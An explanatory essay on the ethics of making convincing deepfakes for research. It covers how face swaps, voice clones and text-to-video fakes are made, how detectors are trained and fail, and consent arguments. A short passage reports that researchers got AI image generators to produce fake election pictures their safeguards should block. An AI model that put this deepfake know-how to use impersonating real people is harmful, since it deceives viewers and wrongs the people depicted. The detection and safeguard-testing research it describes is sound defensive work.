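# The ethics and governance of making convincing deepfakes for research

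## What deepfakes are and why researchers make them

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said, or that shows a realistic person who does not exist. Deepfakes are a type of synthetic media, which are images, audio and video that software has generated or altered, usually using machine learning. A generator is a model or program that produces synthetic media, and a detector is one that estimates whether media is synthetic.

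The term "deepfake" is loosely defined. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) describes conceptual confusion over how deepfake studies relate to broader research on AI-generated content. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) offer a definition that requires media plausible enough to give viewers a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. By that definition, a clumsy face swap that fools nobody is not a deepfake. Researchers seldom have to settle such cases, because unconvincing fakes are of little use for most of their purposes.

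Research deepfakes raise ethical problems because they have to be convincing, and a convincing fake can wrong the person it depicts, mislead people who see it and give abusers something to copy.

### How the main techniques work

*Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) sorts video methods by whether the software replaces the person's identity, the movement of the face, or the entire picture. Voice cloning is the audio counterpart of these methods.

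Face swapping changes the identity and keeps the performance. Suppose an actor records a speech and an editor wants a politician's face on the actor's body. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, describe how the original deepfake method does this. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses a picture of a face into a numerical code, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from the code. The editor trains one encoder on pictures of both people but gives each person a separate decoder. The encoder comes to capture what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as pose and expression, while each decoder learns one person's looks. The editor then runs a frame of the actor through the encoder and passes the code to the politician's decoder:

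$$\text{fake frame} = D_{\text{politician}}\big(E(\text{actor's frame})\big)$$

The system then produces the politician's face in the actor's pose, but the editor must retrain it for every pair of faces. Later systems avoid this. SimSwap, for example, uses an existing face-recognition network to extract a numerical description of someone's identity and feeds that into the generator, so the same trained model can work on new faces.

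Facial reenactment, by contrast, keeps the politician's face but animates it with somebody else's movements. The software tracks a performer's expression, head pose and mouth, often through a 3D model of the face, and redraws the politician making the same movements. Lip-syncing is a similar technique in which the software alters mainly the mouth to match a soundtrack. Steel (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, traced political videos made this way to a network of TikTok and Instagram accounts. The operators take real influencers' faces, add AI voices and redraw the lips to fit a script.

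Voice cloning starts from a text and a short recording of the speaker. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes each step in one such model, which the company Zyphra released in November 2026. One network reduces the recording to 192 numbers that represent the voice. The main model, which Zyphra trained on 6.1 million hours of speech, uses those numbers and the text to predict a sequence of audio codes, with 15 frames of codes per second of sound. A decoder then turns the codes into a waveform. The system doesn't need retraining for a new speaker.

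A maker can also give a model the recording itself with a transcript and have it continue speaking in the same manner. This preserves rhythm and intonation better, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). But if the speaker sounds flat in the recording, the clone may sound flat even where the script calls for anger. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) aims to fix this problem.

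Text-to-video generation needs no original footage. Many such systems use diffusion. During training, engineers add noise to real images or video step by step, and the model learns to undo each step. To generate a new video, the model starts with noise and gradually removes it, guided by a written description. A description alone produces a stranger, so to show a particular person the maker also supplies a reference, such as a picture of their face. *Spatial-Temporal Decoupled Reference Conditioning for Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a single face picture to keep someone's appearance steady through a scene. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how one small extra layer and a fairly short round of training let a video model generate speech in a voice from a short recording. Gazis and colleagues see text-to-video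 as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events.

Video is harder to fake than a still picture because facial geometry, lighting and lip movement must stay consistent from frame to frame. Makers finish by smoothing the edges of the altered region, matching colours and re-encoding the file, which hides many of the remaining visible flaws.

### How much material and skill a fake needs

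By late 2026, deepfake tools need very little recorded material of a person. The Qwen Team's publicly downloadable voice model can imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Rakt (2026), in *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes*, reports that Eleven v4, a commercial model from ElevenLabs, needs ten. For a talking face, Kandinsky Lab (2026), in *Kandinsky S2V 1.0*, offers free models that need one picture, a speech recording and a written prompt. *Avatar V* (2026) describes a system that uses a video of the person, a few seconds to several minutes long, to reproduce their talking style as well as their face.

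These figures are minimums, and the best results take more audio. ElevenLabs' documentation recommends one to two minutes of good audio for its instant clone and 30 to 180 minutes for its professional one. The difference between the minimum and the recommended amount hardly matters for a sitting politician, who has hours of speeches online. It gives a private person a little protection, though less every year.

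A quick voice clone can score as a closer match to a speaker than another real recording of that speaker. Clark and colleagues used a speaker-recognition program to score the likeness of pairs of recordings, on a scale to 100, across dozens of languages. Two genuine recordings of the same person averaged 73.8, while a genuine recording paired with a ZONOS3-Mini clone averaged 81.2. These scores don't show what a listener would notice, and Zyphra had trained the model partly to do well on this measure (it scored 79.8 before that training). On the messier recordings in the test, genuine pairs scored slightly higher than pairs with a clone, 79.3 to 77.3.

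Making a deepfake also takes less skill than it used to. ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a laptop or a smartphone. Installing an open model still takes some confidence with software, but a commercial service requires only an upload. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many tools as free or cheap, and usable anonymously by people with no technical expertise. In an assessment that predates these tools, Tim Hwang of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, expected the time needed to train a model and the supply of data to limit even sophisticated makers of custom fakes. Neither now does much to limit someone making an ordinary clip of a public figure talking.

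### Five reasons to make one

Convincing fakes are already easy to come by, but researchers make more of them for five main purposes. It helps to distinguish these purposes because each leads the researcher to build, show or release something different.

Many researchers want better generators. Li and colleagues point to uses of face swapping in entertainment, virtual avatars and privacy protection, where a swapped face can hide the real one. They built a benchmark of 4K videos with standard tests, so developers can compare methods and see where each fails, for instance when the two faces differ in ethnicity. Work like this deliberately makes the next generation of fakes more convincing.

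Other teams build datasets to train detectors, which learn from examples that somebody must gather or make. Old examples become outdated. Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection tools, says that current fakes evade his own tools, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) provides a varied set of forged faces meant to resemble those a detector encounters outside the laboratory.

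A third purpose is to test security systems, such as whether a bank's voice check accepts a cloned voice, or to test AI models. Before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, asked AI image generators for fake election pictures in the spring and repeated the requests on six of them in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements. This kind of test requires researchers to try to produce what the safeguards should block. The center also tested chatbots as detectors, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

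Psychologists and political scientists make fakes to measure whether people believe a clip, remember it or change their minds because of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one experiment in which listeners mistook AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. Researchers can run a study like that without a new generator or a public release, but they need participants who do not know which recordings are fake.

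The last kind is the demonstration fake, which shows the public or decision-makers what the technology can do. These can be small projects. In 2024 a journalist at GZERO Media paid $22 for an ElevenLabs subscription, uploaded more than ten minutes of audio and let readers hear his own cloned voice. He didn't need to ask anyone else's permission because he was the only person depicted. Demonstrations with famous faces draw more attention, but they raise the question of permission from the people shown.

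All five purposes produce dual-use research, meaning its results can serve both protective and harmful ends. In a generative adversarial network, for years a leading design for making fake faces, developers train one network to produce pictures and another to distinguish them from real ones. They use the second network's successes to correct the first, so the second is in effect a detector that helps make the fakes better. Publications can also serve both ends. In the CSET assessment, Hwang valued the technical literature as a guide to how disinformation actors would probably use deepfakes, but those actors can read it too.

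### Who has a stake

Four parties have something to lose from a research fake, and they differ in whether the researcher can talk to them first.

The depicted person is the real person whose face, body or voice appears in a deepfake. The network that Steel documented used influencers' faces to argue about the trade war between the United States and Canada. In a ten-country survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated sexual or nude imagery of them without consent. A research team can usually find the depicted person and ask for consent.

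Deepfakes also affect viewers, who in an experiment are the participants. Viewers may come away with a false belief about a real person, or feel foolish for having held it. The stolen-face videos drew 22.1 million views between early August and mid-November 2026, and none of the viewers had agreed to be shown them. Study participants at least agree to take part, although the researcher often cannot tell them everything beforehand without ruining the measurement.

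Later victims of misuse are people harmed by someone using a tool, dataset or method that researchers released. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a January 2024 case in which fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to get the engineering firm Arup to authorise $25 million in transfers. The fraudsters may not have used any published research, but if they did, its developers could not have known in advance that Arup's staff would be targeted, let alone asked them to accept the risk.

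The public that relies on recordings is the largest group affected by deepfake research and the easiest to forget, and researchers have no one to ask for permission on its behalf. After a Tomahawk missile struck an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, President Trump suggested that the missile might have been another country's. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* recounted that October how Iran released video as evidence that it was American. Such evidence is useful only while people believe a video can settle a question. Each convincing fake may weaken that belief a little, and anyone with something to hide can use the doubt to dismiss a genuine recording.

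### An imaginary study

A university team might want to know how voters respond to political deepfakes. It would clone a sitting politician's voice and face to make a clip of the politician saying something they never said. It would test the clip on 1,000 people, then publish the clip, the code and the data.

None of this is technically hard. Speeches supply the voice, an official portrait can supply the face, and free models can generate the clip from them. The study's only stated purpose is to measure viewers' reactions, but the release plan would allow other uses. People who build detectors could use the clip and the data, and strangers could use the code to impersonate someone in office. The four parties affected are the politician, the 1,000 participants, anyone a stranger later impersonates or defrauds with the code, and the voters who will one day have to judge whether a genuine recording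 of the same politician is real.

The team has to make its decisions in roughly this order. Early answers narrow the later ones. For example, a team that can use existing clips will have no new cloning code to publish.

1. Does the research question require a new fake at all?
2. Should the team ask the politician, and may it go ahead after a refusal or without asking?
3. What should it tell the participants before and after they see the clip, and what must it put before the ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people before it starts?
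4. Does the law allow the team to make the clip and show it?
5. Which artifacts (the paper, code, trained model, dataset or sample fakes) should it release, to whom and when?
6. Should it also show the clip to the general public as a warning?

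## Whether defence requires building new fakes

The usual justification for making research fakes is that someone has to supply the examples detectors learn from. This is largely right, but it is a much better reason to make fakes with existing tools than to invent a stronger generator, and some defensive work needs no new fakes.

### How a detector learns

Facebook made new fakes for its Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest that ended in 2020. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company paid 3,426 actors, who agreed to have their faces altered, and used some of the footage to make more than 100,000 face-swapped clips. Contestants received 119,154 ten-second clips for training, each labelled as real or fake, and about 84% of them were fake.

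A typical entry found the face in each frame and passed it to a neural network, which produced a probability $p$ that the clip was fake. During training, the software compares that probability with the label and works out a penalty. The contest used a standard one, log loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip. The software adjusts the network slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this over the whole training set many times. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A network that gives a genuine clip a 99% chance of being fake receives a penalty of 4.6, while one that always answers 50% receives 0.69.

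A network can memorise its training clips, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it can detect other fakes. The organisers therefore ranked entries on 10,000 clips that no contestant had seen. Half showed actors who were not in the training set, and half came from the internet.

About 40% of the 2,114 teams had a final score worse than 0.69, the loss from answering 50% every time. The winning entry had a loss of 0.20 on Facebook's own clips and 0.66 on clips from the internet, the latter only slightly better than 0.69.

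Researchers more often report AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{score}(\text{fake}) > \text{score}(\text{genuine})\big)$$

Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. The best entries reached 0.734 on the internet clips.

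AUC takes no account of how rare fakes are, and rarity matters a great deal to anyone who wants to scan a whole platform. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. Take a far more generous rate of one in 10,000, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging only 1% of genuine videos. In a million videos it would catch 90 of the 100 fakes and flag about 10,000 genuine ones, so over 99% of its alarms would be false. To reflect this, the organisers also calculated a weighted precision:

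$$wP = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of fakes a detector catches, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $\alpha$ is how many times rarer fakes are in ordinary traffic than in the test set. Even with $\alpha$ set at only 100, precision fell steeply as the entries caught more fakes. A detector with a high AUC may therefore be useful only to an expert already examining a suspicious clip.

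### What happens when the generator changes

Training reduces a detection network's errors using any feature that helps. If all the fakes in a training set came from one program that leaves a faint regular pattern in the pixels, the network can score well by detecting that pattern and learn nothing else about forgery. It will then classify a fake from a program that doesn't leave the pattern as genuine.

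*XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that detectors do worse on fakes from generators they weren't trained on. The researchers assembled a million images, including fakes from twelve off-the-shelf generators, and trained five models, which process both images and text, to detect the fakes. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of fakes caught, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models scored between 84 and 96 on generators from the training set, but between 25 and 42 on generators the researchers had held back.

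To find out why, the researchers took three existing image-recognition networks and trained small classifiers on their output. The classifiers separated the training images well but did little better than chance on images from the new generators, and larger classifiers did no better. This suggests they failed because they had learned to look for traces of particular generators. Those traces are also fading. The researchers compared the mix of coarse and fine detail in fakes and photographs, and found that fakes from successive editing models had become more like the photographs.

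Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training, scored 72 on the held-back generators, well above all five trained models. That score is still too modest to show that training on fakes can be avoided altogether. On a test where half the images are fake, a program that answers "fake" every time scores 67.

The same weakness appears with fakes that people have circulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that social media users, journalists and others flagged as suspicious during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The AUC of openly available detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. One audio detector fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

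The team then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector reached 75% accuracy and the best audio detector 86%. The best commercial products managed 78% and 89%. Chandra and colleagues infer from the small difference that the companies' advantage may come mainly from their choice of training data, which is a point in favour of the usual justification. (The audio figures need some caution. When the source of a recording was unclear, the team labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which flatters commercial detectors.)

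By 2026 many fakes contained no original footage. Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026), in *SynthForensics*, used eight openly available generators to make 20,445 videos of people. They wrote a description of each of 1,363 real videos, had all eight generators make a video from each description, and had seven of them also animate a still from each original. The real and fake videos therefore show similar scenes, so a detector can't tell them apart by subject matter.

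Twelve face detectors that had done well on FaceForensics++, an older academic collection of altered YouTube videos, lost an average of 27 AUC points on the new fakes, on a 100-point scale. Three detectors designed for fully synthetic video also did badly, including one that needs no training and did about as well as random guessing.

Two of the video detectors also appear in the 2024 study, which makes it possible to follow them from one kind of fake to another. The figures are AUC:

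| Detector | FaceForensics++ | 2024 circulating fakes | The same, after retraining | 2026 generated videos | The same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.996 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| FTCN | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Retraining a detector on the right fakes improves it greatly, though more in the laboratory than on the messier material people post. It can also make the detector worse at catching older fakes. After FTCN was retrained on the 2026 videos, its score on older face swaps fell from 0.997 to 0.57. Leotta and colleagues deliberately used a plain form of retraining to measure this loss, so developers who take steps to preserve performance on older fakes should see a smaller drop.

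Their last experiment bears most directly on whether defenders need to build each new threat before they can detect it. They trained nine detectors from scratch on videos from four of the generators and tested them on the other four. Seven of the nine scored between 88 and 99 on the unfamiliar generators, and one of them, AltFreezing, lost less than half a point compared with the familiar ones. These results are much better than those in *XPlainVerse*. Part of the difference may be that these videos were uncompressed, whereas Narang and colleagues added blur, noise and other damage to their test images, including some kinds absent from training. In a separate test of all fifteen detectors as released, heavy compression alone cut the average AUC on the new videos from 68 to 45, so scores as high as 99 are unlikely on clips that have been sent through a messaging app.

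Detectors can fail for reasons other than an unfamiliar generator. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* that widely available general-purpose AI systems can undermine leading detectors, even when the user is not an expert and follows the providers' rules.

Changing what a detector measures may protect it against deliberate evasion better than making more fakes. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, tested seven recent detectors on images that other researchers had designed to fool detectors. One that had scored 100% on a well-known dataset scored 50% on these images. The best of the seven scored 81.9%, and the team raised that to 97.15% by changing which image features it measures, without training it on any of the attack images. They still needed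 attack images to test the change, but they could use a published set.

### Existing tools or a stronger generator

Inventing a better generator expands what people can do, whereas making a fake with an existing tool only adds another example of what they can already do. A grant application may describe both as "work on deepfake detection", but the results above come almost entirely from fakes made with existing tools.

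Narang and colleagues used off-the-shelf generators, and Leotta and colleagues used open ones. Facebook's researchers made most of their clips with the kind of face-swapping software the public was already using, because they wanted a dataset that resembled real deepfakes. They also included some poor methods to represent low-effort fakes, and argued that a huge collection of uneven quality is more useful than a small, polished one. Training a detector requires varied, relevant examples more than it requires the most convincing fakes anyone can make.

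Dolhansky and colleagues also criticised a rival dataset, DeeperForensics-1.0, because all its training fakes came from a single generator that its creators had designed themselves. Nobody had used that generator to make a public deepfake, so learning to recognise its output was of limited help in detecting the fakes in circulation.

Inventing a new generator in order to defend against it adds little to detection, whether or not detectors carry over well from one generator to another. If they do, as most did in *SynthForensics*, a varied set of existing generators is enough to train them. If they carry over badly, as in *XPlainVerse*, a detector trained on the new generator's output will mostly catch fakes from that generator, which no attacker has unless the researchers release it.

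This argument has a gap, because detectors trained on one family of generators may not work on another. The detectors that Leotta and colleagues trained only on fully synthetic video did well on other synthetic video, but most scored just 50 to 65 on older face swaps. When a new family of generators is about to arrive, early examples could help defenders a lot, and somebody has to build the first generator to produce them. A team that makes this case should be able to explain what is new about its generator, beyond a modest improvement in sharpness or lip movement, and why attackers are likely to have something similar soon.

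A new generator may still be worth building for films, avatars or privacy. Its makers should then justify it by those uses and treat any help with detection as a minor benefit.

### What a team can use instead

Before making new fakes, a team can look for ones already in circulation. In the CSET assessment, Hwang proposed a deepfake "zoo", a shared and freely available collection that would add synthetic media as it appeared online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* comes close to this, and it is a harder test than most laboratory datasets because users tended to submit clips they could not judge for themselves.

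A collection of fakes found in circulation can only include those that somebody has already released, perhaps after they have done harm. Labelling them is also slow and uncertain. The head of one labelling team checked a sample of colleagues' work and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels and 9% of the image labels, mostly over whether an item was clear enough to label. The people in the clips also never agreed to appear in them. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a collection like theirs is large enough for testing but too small for large-scale training, and that researchers still need to make fakes. They ask that these fakes include features they found detectors handle badly, such as background music, which cut the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

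Hwang also suggested marking public datasets so that any generator trained on them would produce easily identifiable fakes. This "radioactive" data would greatly reduce the work of detecting fakes made with common tools. It would not help with generators already trained on unmarked data, and a determined attacker can gather their own data.

Detectors can also be trained on simple blended images. A program pastes part of one real face onto another, or onto a slightly altered copy of itself, and the detector learns to find the join. The images need not fool or defame anyone, and the program can produce any number of them. The method suits face swaps, which have a join, but a fully generated frame has none. LAA-Net and FakeSTormer, two detectors that learn from blends, scored almost 100 on FaceForensics++ but 69 and 73 on the paired videos in *SynthForensics*. Leotta and colleagues could not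 retrain either detector on the new videos, because the training requires a map of where the blend lies.

Invented faces avoid wronging a depicted person and still give detectors realistic material. Just over half the videos in *SynthForensics* were generated from text alone. The team screened the descriptions for political figures and identifiable people, and rewrote any that mentioned them. Such videos can help train a detector to recognise a generator's traces, which don't depend on whose face is shown. They are less useful when a test depends on a particular person's identity. A bank that wants to know whether its voice check accepts a clone needs a clone of somebody with an account, though a member of the research team can volunteer. An invented face also protects only the person who would otherwise appear, because a powerful generator is just as useful to a fraudster if its makers tested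 it on invented people.

Some fakes are illegal to make for any purpose, so researchers who want to test for them need a substitute. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material. Engineers normally check whether a model can produce something harmful by asking for it and looking at the output. *Position* (2026) points out that prompting a model for such material violates US law, and lists automatic assessment of models as an open problem. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, offer a partial solution in *Evaluation without Generation*.

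They examine adaptors, which are small files that specialise a large image model for some subject or style. People share these files widely, and some offenders make them to produce abuse images. The method loads an adaptor into its model and feeds in random noise. The model begins its usual process of removing noise, and the software records the activity of chosen inner layers at each step. It never turns the result into a picture. It averages the recordings over $T$ steps and $m$ samples of noise:

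$$\Phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\nu_j)$$

$H^{(t)}(\nu_j)$ is the model's inner activity at step $t$ for noise sample $\nu_j$. The average, $\Phi$, is a fingerprint of how the adaptor has changed the model. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors whose purpose is known, then sorts new adaptors by their fingerprints.

The researchers tested this on three image models, using 18, 34 and 74 abuse-specialised adaptors respectively, along with about 1,000 others from a public platform. The method caught every abuse adaptor, and on the model with the worst result it wrongly flagged 4.21% of harmless ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues present this as evidence that the groups are separable but don't claim near-perfect detection in practice, which is sensible with so few examples. The rarity of abuse adaptors is a problem here too, because even a low error rate affects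 many harmless ones. If a platform received 100,000 harmless adaptors in a month, an error rate of 4.21% would wrongly flag about 4,200 of them for staff to check.

The audit also covers only adaptors. The researchers next want to test it on base models that nobody has adapted, according to Zewe in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. A general model can combine what it learned from lawful images into an illegal image unlike anything in its training data, a problem that *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examined. A search for deliberate specialisation would miss this ability. In November 2026, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) accepted that auditing without output is possible but still listed it among the open problems. It also suggested checking whether somebody has trained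 a model on images of a particular person, which would extend such auditing to sexual deepfakes of adults.

Even this method relies on harmful examples. The researchers neither created nor possessed the abuse adaptors, which offenders had made and authorised organisations held throughout. To check the method first, the researchers trained 2,000 adaptors of their own on lawful images, half of them on adult pornography. An audit of this kind can replace only the fakes made for safety testing. It indicates what a model is for, but a journalist could not use it to check whether a particular clip is genuine.

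### The case for restraint

Some of the best-known advice against building stronger generators comes from researchers who study fakes. Nightingale and Farid (2022) reported in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* that viewers could not tell synthetic faces from real ones and trusted the synthetic faces more. According to Willingham's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing*, the two researchers urged developers to consider whether a technique's risks exceed its benefits. If the risks are greater, they wrote, "we discourage the development of technology simply because it is possible."

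This rule permits a great deal, but its timing matters. A developer should weigh the benefits against the harms before building a generator, when the idea is still easy to abandon. Once the generator works, its makers have a paper to publish and a strong incentive to conclude that the benefits are large.

One objection to restraint in universities is that it achieves nothing because companies will build better generators anyway. The claim about companies is hard to dispute. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that AI images could pass for photographs even when they showed faces people knew. Five of the twelve generators in *XPlainVerse* came from Google and OpenAI.

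But the reply weakens the defensive case for building a new generator as much as the case against it. If companies release better generators every few months, one more from a university adds little danger, but it also adds little for detectors to learn from. Researchers can train detectors on the output of commercial systems, which is what the detectors will encounter in actual use.

A university's generator can also add significantly to the tools already available. Commercial services usually refuse some requests and can close an account, whereas anyone who downloads a model can run it without supervision. This difference deserves only limited weight, since Kim and colleagues judged commercial chatbots a greater danger to detectors than open models. Still, a university can do harm by releasing a capability without controls, even if a company already offers it with some.

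The detection argument does little to justify the imaginary team's fake politician. The team wants to measure how voters react, and one more clip would make almost no difference to a detector that learns from tens of thousands. So the team has to show that its own question requires a new fake. An invented candidate or a clip already in circulation may be enough to test whether voters can spot a deepfake. But an invented candidate can't show whether a fake changes voters' minds about somebody they already have opinions on, and many participants may have seen the existing clips. In that case, the team would have a reason to make a new clip of a real politician, but not to build a better generator.

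## Consent of the people depicted

A team with good reason to make a deepfake of a real politician still has to decide whether to ask the politician first. The case for asking is obvious if the clip could lose the politician votes or damage their reputation. It is less clear how a fake wrongs the people in it if it never leaves the laboratory, as is true of many research fakes. A detector may train on 100,000 clips that no one watches all the way through, and the people in them may never learn that the clips exist.

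### Whether an unseen fake can wrong anyone

The philosopher Carl Öhman described a purer version of this case in 2020, and Kirkpatrick (2026) builds an argument on it in *Deepfakes at face value*. A woman posts ordinary pictures of herself online. A stranger uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her, with technology that guarantees she will never find out and nobody else will ever see the result. Öhman thought most people would feel that the stranger had done something wrong, but it is hard to say what.

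On a view that counts only harm, the man in the story has done nothing wrong. This view holds that deepfakes are bad because they distress people, ruin reputations, help blackmailers, plant false beliefs and make recordings less trustworthy, and the story excludes all of these harms. Kirkpatrick thinks the view is incomplete but grants that it explains what is wrong with a great many deepfakes and leads to a sensible conclusion about some harmless ones. A clearly labelled clip that teaches people about deepfakes need not hurt the person in it. If somebody later removes the label and passes the clip on as real, a defender of the harm-only view can blame that person rather than the maker.

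A team that can foresee its clip losing its label bears some responsibility for the risk that creates, and anyone who cares about harm should care about that risk. Öhman's story also assumes a guarantee that the fake will stay private, which no real laboratory can offer, since people hack servers and lose laptops. The harm-only view therefore forbids more than it first seems to, but it still gives no reason to object to the fake itself. On that view, better encryption weakens the objection and perfect encryption would remove it.

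De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, asks whether the depicted person would object to a deepfake, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. The first question matters most. Other people know us by our faces and voices, so someone who makes them say things against our will interferes with who we are to others. De Ruiter cites interviews with women who had found themselves in deepfake pornography, one of whom described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" The resulting right to "digital self-representation" is fairly narrow. It forbids realistic footage, made from data about a person's face or voice, that the person would object to, but it does not let people control everything that others post about them.

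De Ruiter holds that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its target even if only the target saw it. In Öhman's story, not even the target sees it. Kirkpatrick argues that theories like de Ruiter's can't cover this case, because a clip that stays hidden doesn't change a person's social identity. This seems right about the part of de Ruiter's argument that concerns how others see us. But de Ruiter also relies on Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means, which doesn't depend on anyone else seeing the clip.

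De Ruiter's account gives researchers a useful standard, under which a deepfake may be acceptable without explicit consent if the maker has no reason to expect "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval". A research team would not always need a signed form, but it could not get around a foreseeable refusal by choosing not to ask.

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, addresses the unseen fake more directly by looking at how people make images rather than who views them. Sexual images need their own consent, separate from consent to the act. A couple who have sex in a rented flat, for example, have not agreed to be filmed by the owner's hidden camera. An image can be "of" someone because it looks like them or because it was made from a photograph of them, and editing need not break either connection. Victorian studios slimmed their sitters' waists, and a phone can now apply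 a filter before the picture exists. Benn concludes that no sharp line divides photographs from doctored images where the need for consent could lapse, so making pornography from someone's picture without their consent wrongs them even if nobody looks at it.

The connection through a photograph matters for datasets because it can hold even when nobody could recognise the person. A face swap contains two people, and on this account the person whose body remains may have a claim, as well as the person whose face is added. Benn doubts that using a single pixel from one person's photograph to colour another person's skin would be enough to create this connection, but leaves the exact line for later work. A large generator learns from so many faces that each may contribute very little to it.

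How far the argument extends beyond pornography is less clear. Benn suggests that it covers other images whose content or use demands consent, and that it explains why politicians have reason to object to fake speeches whatever the effect on voters. But Benn gives this only a few lines, and the main argument depends on sex creating a special demand for consent. A reason to object is also weaker than a veto. A dataset clip of a stranger turning and smiling is even further from the cases that make the argument persuasive.

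Kirkpatrick's own theory also covers non-sexual fakes. It starts from the idea that people can wrong you without doing any damage. Someone who walks through your house while you are out, touching nothing, has still wronged you, because it was up to you who came in. Kirkpatrick thinks we have a similar authority over the use of our faces and voices as raw material for new performances. The main analogy is a forged cheque. Suppose you owe a man £50 and mean to pay, but he steals your chequebook, forges your signature and pays himself exactly £50. He has only what you owed him, but he has still wronged you, because it was up to you whether to write the cheque. In the same way, a deepfake maker produces a performance that only the depicted person had the authority to give.

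If making a deepfake of someone without their consent wrongs them even when no viewer is deceived, labels don't solve the problem. A watermark on the clip or a debriefing after the experiment protects viewers but not the person depicted.

Kirkpatrick then has to explain why we may paint a celebrity, draw a rude cartoon of a minister or show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph. Kirkpatrick's answer is that a painter uses skill to interpret the subject, whereas deepfake software processes the subject's biometric data to simulate their presence. This is the weakest part of the argument. A visual-effects artist could build much the same clip by hand, at greater expense, and it's hard to see why the politician should have a complaint about only one version. A labelled clip is no more passed off as the politician's own act than a painting is. Kirkpatrick replies that the wrong was never that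 anybody was confused, but then whether a clip wrongs the politician depends almost entirely on what kind of tool the maker used.

Kirkpatrick also admits that some people see a private deepfake as little more than a sexual fantasy with technical help. He calls this a "genuine intuition stalemate" and offers his theory to readers who already feel that something is wrong. Fewer of them will feel that way about research material. In one variation of Kirkpatrick's story, an algorithm picks its victims by lottery from stores of public photographs, so the maker never learns who they are. Automated datasets are built in a similar way, and if the people in them are only talking or smiling, many readers will see nothing wrong.

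Researchers can adopt a working rule before philosophers settle this. Outside Öhman's perfectly sealed room, it is wrong on all four views to make a sexual fake without consent. The views differ over mild, well-guarded fakes of people who probably wouldn't mind. It therefore seems reasonable to require permission by default and to expect any team that goes without it to give a reason, which should be stronger the more intimate or damaging the content.

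### Where datasets get their faces

FaceForensics++ (2019), the older academic collection on which many detectors train, uses 1,000 videos from YouTube. Collecting videos this way is cheap and provides a variety of faces, cameras and lighting. Whoever uploaded each clip had accepted the site's terms, but the people who appear in it may not have. Benn argues that clicking "accept" hardly counts as consent anyway, because users seldom understand what they are agreeing to and can't easily refuse services they depend on.

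Google instead paid actors that same year to record the footage for its DeepFakeDetection set. Facebook did the same with more than 3,000 actors for its detection contest, which makes it hard to argue that researchers can't ask everyone in a big dataset for consent. But asking costs money, and a team that uses paid footage may still need some clips already in circulation for testing.

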